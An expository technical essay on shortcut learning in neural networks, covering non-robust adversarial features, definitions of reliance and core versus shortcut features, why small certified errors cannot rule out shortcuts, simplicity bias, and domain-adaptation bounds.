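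For a two-class task with labels $y=\pm1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *useful* if, for some $\rho>0$,

$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho ,$$

and *robust* if it stays useful under the worst allowed change $\delta$, so that for some $\gamma>0$,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

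Suppose $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.5 and an allowed change can lower it by 2 on every image. The worst-case average is then −1.5, so the feature indicates the wrong class on average. Such a feature is useful but non-robust.

On CIFAR-10, the team allowed changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. The largest allowed change, spread evenly across an image's 3,072 colour values, shifts each value by about 0.9% of its range.

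To build a "robust" training set, they first trained a network *adversarially*, on images altered at every step to raise its loss. This makes the network less likely to use non-robust features. For each training image, they then picked a second image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations for both images. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network does not use should still come from the second image, so they should not predict the label. As a control, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way from an ordinarily trained network.

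They then trained new networks on these sets by the ordinary method. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the CIFAR-10 test images, with and without adversarial changes:

| Training | No change | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, "robust" set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
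| Ordinary, "non-robust" set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The "robust" set gave some protection without adversarial training, though much less than adversarial training provides, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The construction also assumes that adjusting the features one network uses leaves all other features unchanged, which the team could not check directly.

Their next experiment used images that look mislabelled to people. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image by at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as the target. One version used random targets, and the other always used the next class in a fixed order, so that every dog was labelled "frog" even though people would still see a dog.

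The team trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

The result for shifted targets is stronger evidence than the result for random targets, where the alterations can add a faint trace of the target class's visible features. With shifted targets, a network that used only visible features would label every dog a frog and get every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns too faint for people to notice, and those patterns also predict the correct labels of natural photographs.

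Some adversarial examples do not work through such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples of this kind, and that a network cannot learn to classify normal images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

### Real patterns or artefacts

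Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as part of the data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that useful features that people cannot recognise may be real patterns or *artefacts*, and that successful prediction does not show which they are. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced when an instrument interacts with the world, such as a lens flare.

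Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of finitely many smooth waves can approximate a signal with a sudden jump, but it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal. Buckner points out that it might help to measure the timing of heartbeats but could cause serious mistakes in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

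His opposite example is plumage. A bird's feathers can have real contrasts that most people cannot see but many animals can, because they have four types of colour receptor.

Buckner connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", so the observations alone give no reason to prefer the second claim.

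Eric Wallace raised a different objection to the experiment with mislabelled images. The altered images were made using a network trained on correct labels, so the new network may have copied what the old one had learned. Buckner reports that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information. Their reply supports the claim that the patterns are predictive but does not show whether they are artefacts of the networks.

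Buckner suggests analysing the same data with many different methods, since a feature that all of them find is less likely to be an artefact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test of this kind with supervised learning and three methods that learn from images without labels. They compared each method's accuracy on the robust and non-robust sets with its accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the least successful method retained 79% of its accuracy with the robust set but only 31% with the non-robust set. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The results are evidence that these features differ from ordinary visual ones, but a real pattern can be useful to only one method, just as some plumage colours are visible only to some animals.

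### When nobody has the concept

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to cues from his trainer. Researchers use the horse's name for networks that succeed through features that fail in other settings. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network succeeds through features that generalise well but that no human has a concept for.

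One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. Two of its three internal units came to track the pendulum's spring constant and damping constant, although nobody had supplied these quantities, and the third was barely active. The researchers could recognise the constants because they already knew what to compare the units with. For a poorly understood system, they might not know what to look for. Boge argues that networks are likely to learn features for which people have no concepts, but he does not document a case where one has. If he is right, people's inability to understand a feature is weak evidence that it is a shortcut.

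### Defining reliance

Reliance is a property of the model and not of the feature, and an intervention can define it. Suppose the animal $a$, the background $b$ and all remaining details $u$ determine a photograph $x=g(a,b,u)$. The reliance of a classifier $h$ on the background is

$$R_b(h)=\Pr\big[h(g(a,b,u))\neq h(g(a,b',u))\big],$$

where $b'$ is the other background and the probability is over a stated distribution of photographs. If swapping grass and sand changes the answer for 300 of 1,000 photographs, the estimated reliance is 30%.

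A correlation between a model's answers and the background does not show that the model relies on the background. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand. A perfect classifier that uses only the animal's shape answers "cow" for 95% of the photographs with grass, even though swapping the background never changes its answer.

A related test is to remove a feature's information from the data. Boge describes a particle-physics study by Chang and colleagues, who reweighted simulated collisions so that a particle's mass no longer helped to classify them. In one simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered. This shows that the network's success depended on the removed information, although reweighting also slightly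 changed the distributions of other variables.

### Defining core and shortcut features

Let $\mathcal F$ be a stated set of conditions that includes training, and let $D_e$ be the distribution of examples in condition $e$. A feature $\varphi$ is *core* for $\mathcal F$, with tolerance $\eta$, if a single rule $r$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[r(\varphi(x))\neq y\big]\le\eta\qquad\text{for every }e\in\mathcal F .$$

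The tolerance must be below the error of guessing. For a *shortcut feature*, some rule keeps the error within this tolerance in training, but no single rule does so in every condition.

In Steinmann and colleagues' account, people decide which features are relevant to the intended task, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is *spurious*. A *shortcut* occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Such a correlation may exist in the world, as with waterbirds often being on water, or come from the sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

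Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because the definition identifies solutions that people did not intend. If waterbirds appeared on water in every condition of interest, the background would be core in the sense above, but relying on it would still be a shortcut. The definition based on conditions instead identifies features that will stop working.

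Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define both kinds of feature through pairs of examples in a two-class task. Every feature takes two values, and a core feature has the same value for two examples exactly when their labels match. To compare features $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a model $h$, let $\Omega_\alpha$ contain the pairs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$, and let $\Omega_\beta$ contain the pairs that differ in $\beta$ but agree in $\alpha$. For each set $k\in\{\alpha,\beta\}$, they compute

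$$S_k=\mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\Omega_k}\big[\mathbf 1\{h(x)=h(x')\}-\mathbf 1\{y=y'\}\big].$$

Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha<S_\beta$, and the *shortcut bias* is $(S_\beta-S_\alpha)/2$.

Let $\alpha$ be the background and $\beta$ the animal. A model that uses only the background gives different answers for the same animal on two backgrounds, so $S_\alpha=-1$. It gives the same answer for two animals on one background, so $S_\beta=1$ and the bias is 1. For a model that uses only the animal, $S_\alpha$, $S_\beta$ and the bias are all 0.

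This definition measures something close to reliance, but the two photographs in a pair may also differ in lighting, pose and much else. It also counts many features as shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that if a core feature exists, every model that is right on some examples and wrong on others has a shortcut feature relative to it. One reason is that the model's own output counts as a feature, because it is a two-valued function of the input. For a model that mistakes some cows for camels and some camels for cows, this feature has the maximum bias of 1, even if the mistakes come only from blurred photographs.

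The shortcut bias also changed during training. On handwritten digits in two colours, the network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding noise to the images increased the bias, while smaller batches reduced it.

### Features that never come apart

If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, no two photographs show different animals on the same background. The shortcut bias is then undefined, and the animal and the background both meet Li, Gai and Zhang's definition of a core feature. Reliance is still well defined if someone can edit the background or photograph a cow on a beach. A model that uses shape and one that uses background would agree on every original photograph but disagree on every photograph with a swapped background.

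Some features cannot vary independently, even in principle. Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so it cannot change while weight and height stay fixed. A model's reliance on the index is undefined if both must stay fixed, but its reliance on weight at a fixed height is defined. Anyone claiming that a model relies on a feature has to state which other features stay fixed.

### Models that use both features

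Suppose a model answers "cow" if it detects either a cow's shape or grass. For a cow on grass, changing only the animal or only the background leaves the answer the same. Testing only such photographs this way would show no reliance on either feature, although they are the only features the model uses. For a camel on sand, changing either feature alone changes the answer. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common, the average reliance on each feature is 50%. Testing each kind separately, and changing both features together, gives more information than this average.

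The result also depends on which output the test measures. Let the animal be $a=\pm1$ and the background $b=\pm1$, and let the model classify by the sign of $2a+b$. Swapping the background changes the score by 2 but never changes its sign, so the measured reliance on the background is zero if the test uses only the predicted class. But if fog reduces $a$ to $\pm0.3$, the background determines every prediction.

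### Core in which conditions?

If a model has to tell cows from camels only in photographs where cows are on grass and camels are on sand, the background is a core feature. If the conditions also include photographs of cows on beaches, the background becomes a shortcut. With the training distribution and the tolerance fixed, adding conditions can turn a core feature into a shortcut but never the reverse, because a single rule has to work in all the conditions.

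Whether a feature counts as real or spurious also depends on the label. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the correlation with the bird's own features would be spurious.

The non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments can count as core for unaltered photographs from the same source, if the tolerance is loose enough. They become shortcuts if the conditions include an adversary who can change each colour value by about 1%. The disagreement over whether they are bugs or features is therefore partly about which conditions matter.

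## Whether a small certified error rules out shortcuts

A small certified error restricts a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the data contain inputs on which the shortcut and a core feature predict different labels. Without such inputs, a model with a certified error close to zero may still rely entirely on the shortcut.

### The argument from equal errors

1. A bound for i.i.d. data limits a model's error on the training distribution $D$.
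2. Two models that give the same answer on every input that occurs under $D$ have the same error on $D$.
3. For some distributions, one of two such models follows a core feature and the other follows a shortcut.
4. For those distributions, no limit on the error on $D$ can show which feature a model follows.

Suppose the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and every low digit in the data is green and every high one red. One model uses only the shape and another only the colour, and both classify every image correctly. If someone swaps the colours, the shape model still makes no mistakes, but the colour model gets every image wrong. A larger sample, a tighter bound or a held-out test from the same source would not distinguish the two models, because all of these concern images with the original colouring.

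The same problem arises outside neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/\tau$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\tau$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this growth rate, which is 0.2 per day both when $\beta=0.3$ and $\tau=10$ and when $\beta=0.7$ and $\tau=2$. Both versions therefore fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 5%.

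### When the shortcut predicts better

The coloured-digit data set from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) is less tidy than the example above, and worse for certificates. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how it is built. The label depends on the digit, but a random 25% of labels are flipped. There are two training sets of 30,000 images each. The colour disagrees with the final label in 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.

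A rule that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in all three sets, while a rule that uses only colour is wrong on 15% of the combined training data and 90% of the test data. With 60,000 training examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the colour rule at 15.5% and that of the shape rule at 25.5%, if both rules were chosen before seeing the data. Both bounds are valid for the training distribution, but the colour rule has the lower one even though it fails on the test data. More data would not change this order, because no model can beat the colour rule on the training distribution.

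D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the shortcut. In an *underspecified* problem, a model that uses the core feature is as accurate as one that uses the shortcut, but the training objective does not favour it. The digits whose colour always matches the label are an extreme case of underspecification.

### Does the complexity penalty help?

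Two models with the same error can have different certificates, because most bounds add a penalty that depends on the model. If relying on core features led to smaller penalties, the certificate would contain information that the error alone does not.

The description-length bound shows that the penalty can favour the shortcut. Take 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose a shortcut model takes 100 bits to describe and has a training error of 5%, while a core model takes 10,000 bits and has a training error of 1%. Their certificates are

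$$0.05+\sqrt{\frac{100\ln2+\ln20}{100{,}000}}=7.7\%,\qquad 0.01+\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\ln2+\ln20}{100{,}000}}=27.3\%.$$

The core model makes a fifth as many mistakes on the training set, but its certificate is more than three times as large. If the training error rates stay the same as the sample grows, the shortcut has the smaller certificate until $n$ reaches about 1.75 million, where both certificates are 5.5%. If both models had zero training error, as with the perfectly coloured digits, the shorter one would have the smaller certificate at every sample size.

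A learning rule can also select a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the *minimum description length* rule, which selects the shortest predictor consistent with the data. On the digits whose colour perfectly predicts the label, this rule selects the colour model if checking a colour takes fewer bits than recognising a shape.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows mistakes. It minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the model. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, each label takes about 0.29 bits when the model is wrong 5% of the time and 0.08 bits when it is wrong 1% of the time. In the example above, the core model saves 0.21 bits per label but takes 9,900 more bits to describe, so its total is shorter from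 about 48,000 examples onwards. With 50,000 examples, this learner would choose the core model even though the shortcut still has by far the better certificate.

Which model has the lower certificate also depends on the code. Suppose that, before drawing the sample, someone reserves the one-bit string "0" for the core model and puts a "1" in front of every other description. The core model's certificate falls from 27.3% to 1.6%, and the shortcut's stays at 7.7%. The models are the same, and the new certificates are as valid as the old ones. The core model's is now lower only because someone specified that model in advance and chose the code to favour it. A penalty can favour a core feature if the prior already does, but it cannot be used to identify which feature is core.

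### What a small certificate does exclude

In most real data, the shortcut sometimes fails. Let $p$ be the share of minority examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. If $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\mathrm{maj}}$ are a model's error rates on the minority and on all other examples, then

$$L(h)=p\,L_{\min}(h)+(1-p)\,L_{\mathrm{maj}}(h)\ \ge\ p\,L_{\min}(h).$$

A certificate of $L(h)\le e$ therefore implies that $L_{\min}(h)\le e/p$. With $p=5\%$ and $e=2\%$, the model is wrong on at most 40% of the minority examples. A model that followed the shortcut alone would be wrong on all of them, so the certificate rules out such a model. It also rules out a model that guesses by coin flip on the minority, because its total error would be at least 2.5%.

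A model may make all its mistakes on the minority examples, so the limit $e/p$ cannot be improved without more information. If $e$ is at least as large as $p$, the model could get every minority example wrong, and the certificate does not limit its error on them. No certificate helps when $p=0$, as with the perfectly coloured digits.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' 1.55% certificate for MNIST would rule out sole reliance on any shortcut that fails on more than 1.55% of the digits. Lotfi and colleagues' 58.2% certificate for CIFAR-10 would not rule out even a shortcut that is wrong on 55% of the images. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% on a group that makes up 5% of the data requires a certificate of 0.5% or lower. A held-out test can provide one with about 600 examples if the model gets them all right.

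The calculation needs a value for $p$, which the certificate does not supply. Someone has to know what the shortcut is and how often it fails in the training distribution, so the calculation cannot be done for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. If 500 of 10,000 randomly chosen examples belong to the minority, Hoeffding's inequality gives a $p$ of at least 3.8% with 95% confidence. The limit on minority error then rises from 40% to 53%, and the combined confidence falls to 90% if the certificate also holds at 95%.

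A low minority error also doesn't show that the model uses the core feature. Suppose 5% of the digits have the wrong colour, and those images alone have a faint mark in one corner. A model can classify every image correctly without using the digit's shape, by following the colour when the mark is absent and reversing its answer when the mark is present.

Marty and colleagues built images with a similar weakness. The digit's shape determines the label up to noise, the colour's link to the label varies between environments, and a watermark in the last column of pixels helps to identify the environment. The most accurate model uses all three, but it may fail in an environment with new watermarks. Their theory predicts that a model will favour the colour when trained on a small sample, the shape with a larger one, and all three features with a still larger one. They report that neural networks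 changed features as predicted. More data can therefore move a model from a shortcut to a core feature, and still more data can make it rely on shortcuts again.

With one more assumption, the certificate does limit reliance on the shortcut. Suppose changing only the shortcut turns a typical majority example into a typical minority example with the same label, and vice versa. Because the label stays the same, at least one of the model's two answers is wrong whenever they differ. The probability that the answer changes is therefore at most $L_{\mathrm{maj}}+L_{\min}$, which is at most $e/p$ when $p$ is no more than one half. With $p=5\%$ and $e=2\%$, reliance is at most 40%. The corner mark breaks the assumption, because recolouring an ordinary digit does not add the mark. The error bound alone cannot establish the assumption, because checking it requires knowing how the examples arose.

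### A bias towards simple features

When several solutions fit the data, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this with artificial data, controlling how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it.

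In their theorem, two input coordinates each determine the label perfectly, and the rest are noise. The first coordinate is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. The second is 0 for one class and either $-1$ or $+1$ for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds. A network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, learns weights for the first coordinate that are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those for the second, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Its test error is tiny, although it hardly uses the second coordinate.

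The team found the same preference in standard image networks. They placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four architectures, including ResNet50, learned to classify the pairs perfectly. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their answers, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

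Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another data set, one simple coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of the more complex coordinates predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks reached 100% test accuracy when trained without the simple coordinate. When trained with it, they reached about 95%, and randomising that coordinate lowered their accuracy to 50%. A certified error of at most 6% would therefore be consistent with complete reliance on the simple coordinate. Averaging several networks or training them on adversarial examples did not make them use the complex coordinates.

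Simplicity is easy to define for these data sets but not for photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks need a separate argument.

Factors other than simplicity also affect which features a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut, and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier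 used the shortcut to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did.

Networks sometimes preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for instance when it had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it, and further layers increased it. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more pixels than the object.

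Amplifying a feature barely changes how many bits a rule based on it needs, so a description-length penalty would not reflect a bias towards amplified features. A norm-based penalty could strengthen that bias. If a shortcut feature is made 64 times stronger, a linear classifier can get the same margin from it with a weight 64 times smaller, which lowers the penalty for using the shortcut.

### Why training learns the shortcut first

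In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) track how the two features compete during training. Each input has $d$ coordinates, each $-1$ or $+1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, and neither is informative alone. The third coordinate, $x_3$, is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples at every step.

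At first, the weights on both features can grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts with a large advantage because it correlates with the label on its own. It soon determines nearly all the network's answers. The network then classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient for learning the real rule. At the end of the training period in the theorem, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. Without the shortcut, training for about this long would be enough to learn the real rule.

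The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\ln d$, so the minority share vanishes as $d$ grows. The network's population error is close to $\lambda$, so it vanishes too. A certificate could therefore approach zero for a network that gets almost every minority example wrong. The $e/p$ calculation correctly gives no guarantee here, because $e$ cannot fall much below $p$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar study a constant minority share $\lambda$ using simulations and an idealised analysis of one hidden unit. In simulations with 100 coordinates, the network eventually learned the real rule if $\lambda$ was large enough, although some units continued to track the shortcut. In the idealised analysis, the weight on the real rule grows at rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, so reducing the minority share from 10% to 1% makes this growth about four times slower. A network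 may therefore rely on the shortcut only because training stopped too early.

### When more imbalance helps

A larger minority can make the core feature harder to learn, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found in some small networks in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the task was to tell whether their sum was even or odd. The shortcut was whether the largest number was even or odd. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 16,384 lists for 15,000 passes. A run counted as a success if the network at some point got all 2,048 lists right in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

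The table gives the number of successes in 30 runs, by the share of training examples in which the shortcut was correct. An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the input to combine.

| Network | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two attention heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one attention head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

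Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger networks learn the shortcut quickly and then get most examples right with confidence. The remaining errors come from the minority of examples where the shortcut fails, which then dominate the gradient and push the network towards the real rule. When the shortcut was correct 90% of the time, the minority's gradient in the two-layer, two-head network was on average about 17 times as large as the majority's at the end of training. This evidence is correlational, as they did not intervene on the gradients to test the explanation.

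The result is compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which requires a vanishing minority. Here the minority was 10% of the data, and training lasted thousands of passes. The effect of network size is less general, because on one related task a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the largest network succeeded at some point, but 15 of these later returned to nearly complete reliance on the shortcut.

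Even in the best setting, seven of the 30 runs failed, although they differed from the successful ones only in their random seed. The data, architecture and training settings therefore did not determine which feature a network would use. In this experiment, a certificate could distinguish the two extremes, because a network that follows only the shortcut has an error of 10% and one that has learned the rule has an error of zero.

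### Equal scores, different behaviour

On more realistic tasks, random seeds can change a network's behaviour without changing its test score. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. They also adapted a larger network, BiT, to ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the networks on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

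| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

A certificate computed from the ordinary test images would be almost identical for all 50 ResNets, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied far more. Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted which networks would be most accurate on distorted images. Pairs of ResNets disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images on average, so premise 2 does not apply to them exactly. Networks can have equal errors without agreeing on every input, so the problem is more common than the argument requires.

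The distortions show that the networks differ but not which features they use. A test on BERT, a language model from 2018, comes closer to measuring reliance. Researchers trained five copies of BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. Each model then rated how similar a sentence about a person in some profession was to the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The researchers measured how closely the difference between the two ratings tracked the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so models with nearly the same test score differed greatly in how closely they followed gender stereotypes about professions.

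Similarly, ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital could not tell from the standard test score how well one of these networks would work with a new type of camera.

The training objective also affects whether a model relies on shortcuts. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the input, so it can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answer. A *generative classifier* learns what the inputs of each class look like, then picks the class that makes the new input most likely. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two on data with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with the background, and in CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender. CivilComments consists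 of online comments. The worst group is the one on which a model is least accurate.

| Data | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Generative: average | Generative: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The two kinds of classifier also had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. But on CelebA and CivilComments, the model with the higher average accuracy had lower accuracy on its worst group. Someone choosing by a tight certificate of average error would pick the ordinary classifier for CivilComments, by a margin of about 11 points, although the generative one is 8 points more accurate on the worst group.

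## Guarantees when the data change

A generalisation bound proved for one distribution does not limit the error on data from another. Some theorems do bound that error, but they require a different assumption, about how the two distributions are related. That assumption determines which shortcuts the guarantee can exclude.

### From one source to another

In *domain adaptation*, a model learns from labelled data from a *source* distribution $D$ but has to work on a *target* distribution $D'$, with few or no target labels. An example from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the source and target errors. For two-class tasks, they proved that every model $h$ in a family $H$ satisfies

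$$L'(h)\le L(h)+\tfrac12 d_H(D,D')+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big[L(g)+L'(g)\big],$$

$$\tfrac12 d_H(D,D')=\sup_{g,g'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{D}[g(x)\ne g'(x)]-\Pr_{D'}[g(x)\ne g'(x)]\Big| .$$

The *divergence* $d_H$ is large if some pair of models disagrees much more often on one distribution than on the other. The term $\lambda$ is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the model that minimises this sum. The bound holds because $h$ can be wrong on a target input only if $h^*$ is wrong or $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence, and their disagreement on the source is at most $L(h)+L(h^*)$.

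Suppose the task is to tell low digits from high ones, and colour agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source but only 50% in the target. The family contains a perfect shape model and a colour model. They disagree on 5% of source images and 50% of target images, so half the divergence is at least 0.45. The shape model has zero error on both distributions, so $\lambda=0$, but the theorem cannot guarantee it a target error below 45%. If half the divergence is exactly 0.45, the colour model's bound is 50%, which is its true target error. The theorem adds the same amount to every model's source error, so the colour model's failure also loosens the bound for the shape model.

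Restricting the family to models that do not take colour as an input would solve this. If the shapes have the same distribution in both places, the divergence is then zero and the shape model's guaranteed error is 0%. But choosing this restriction requires already knowing that colour is the shortcut.

Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs, because it involves comparing two models' answers with each other. The theorem adds a margin for error in this estimate. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the margin is 32 percentage points at 95% confidence, even for a VC dimension of 3. Checking that $\lambda$ is small is harder because it requires target labels. Anyone with those labels could test the model directly. If it made no mistakes on 500 target examples, its target error would be at most 0.6%, again at 95% confidence.

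### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an algorithm that sees labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples needs both a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. This holds even under *covariate shift*, the common assumption that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

Coloured digits illustrate why the divergence matters. Suppose colour and shape always agree in the source and always disagree in the target. The target labels could follow either shape or colour. Each possibility fits the source data and leaves the labelling rule unchanged, and in each some model has zero error on both source and target, so $\lambda=0$. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and each prediction it makes on a target image is wrong in one of them, so its target error is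 at least 50% in at least one case.

A small divergence between source and target inputs does not guarantee low target error either. Suppose 1,000 target inputs and 1,000 source inputs alternate along a line, starting with a target input on the left. All source labels are 0, and the models are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. The numbers of source and target inputs in any interval differ by at most one, so half the divergence is only 0.001. But if all the target labels are 1, a threshold that is right on every source input is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 target inputs. The target labels might also all be 0, and the unlabelled inputs would be the same in both cases.

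*Reweighting* the source examples to resemble the target inputs is a common remedy, but it can increase the target error. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which labels every target input 0. Reweighting leaves only the source examples above 0.9, so the algorithm learns to predict 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. Both cases are compatible with covariate shift if the source and target inputs above 0.9 lie on alternating points.

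More unlabelled data can help under stronger assumptions, but the amount needed may be impractical. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small family of models contains a perfect one for the target. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled.

### Groups named in advance

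Much stronger guarantees are possible if the proportions of known groups change but no new groups appear and each group keeps its own distribution. Let $L_g(h)$ be the error of $h$ within group $g$. The error on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the *worst-group error*, $\max_g L_g(h)$.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

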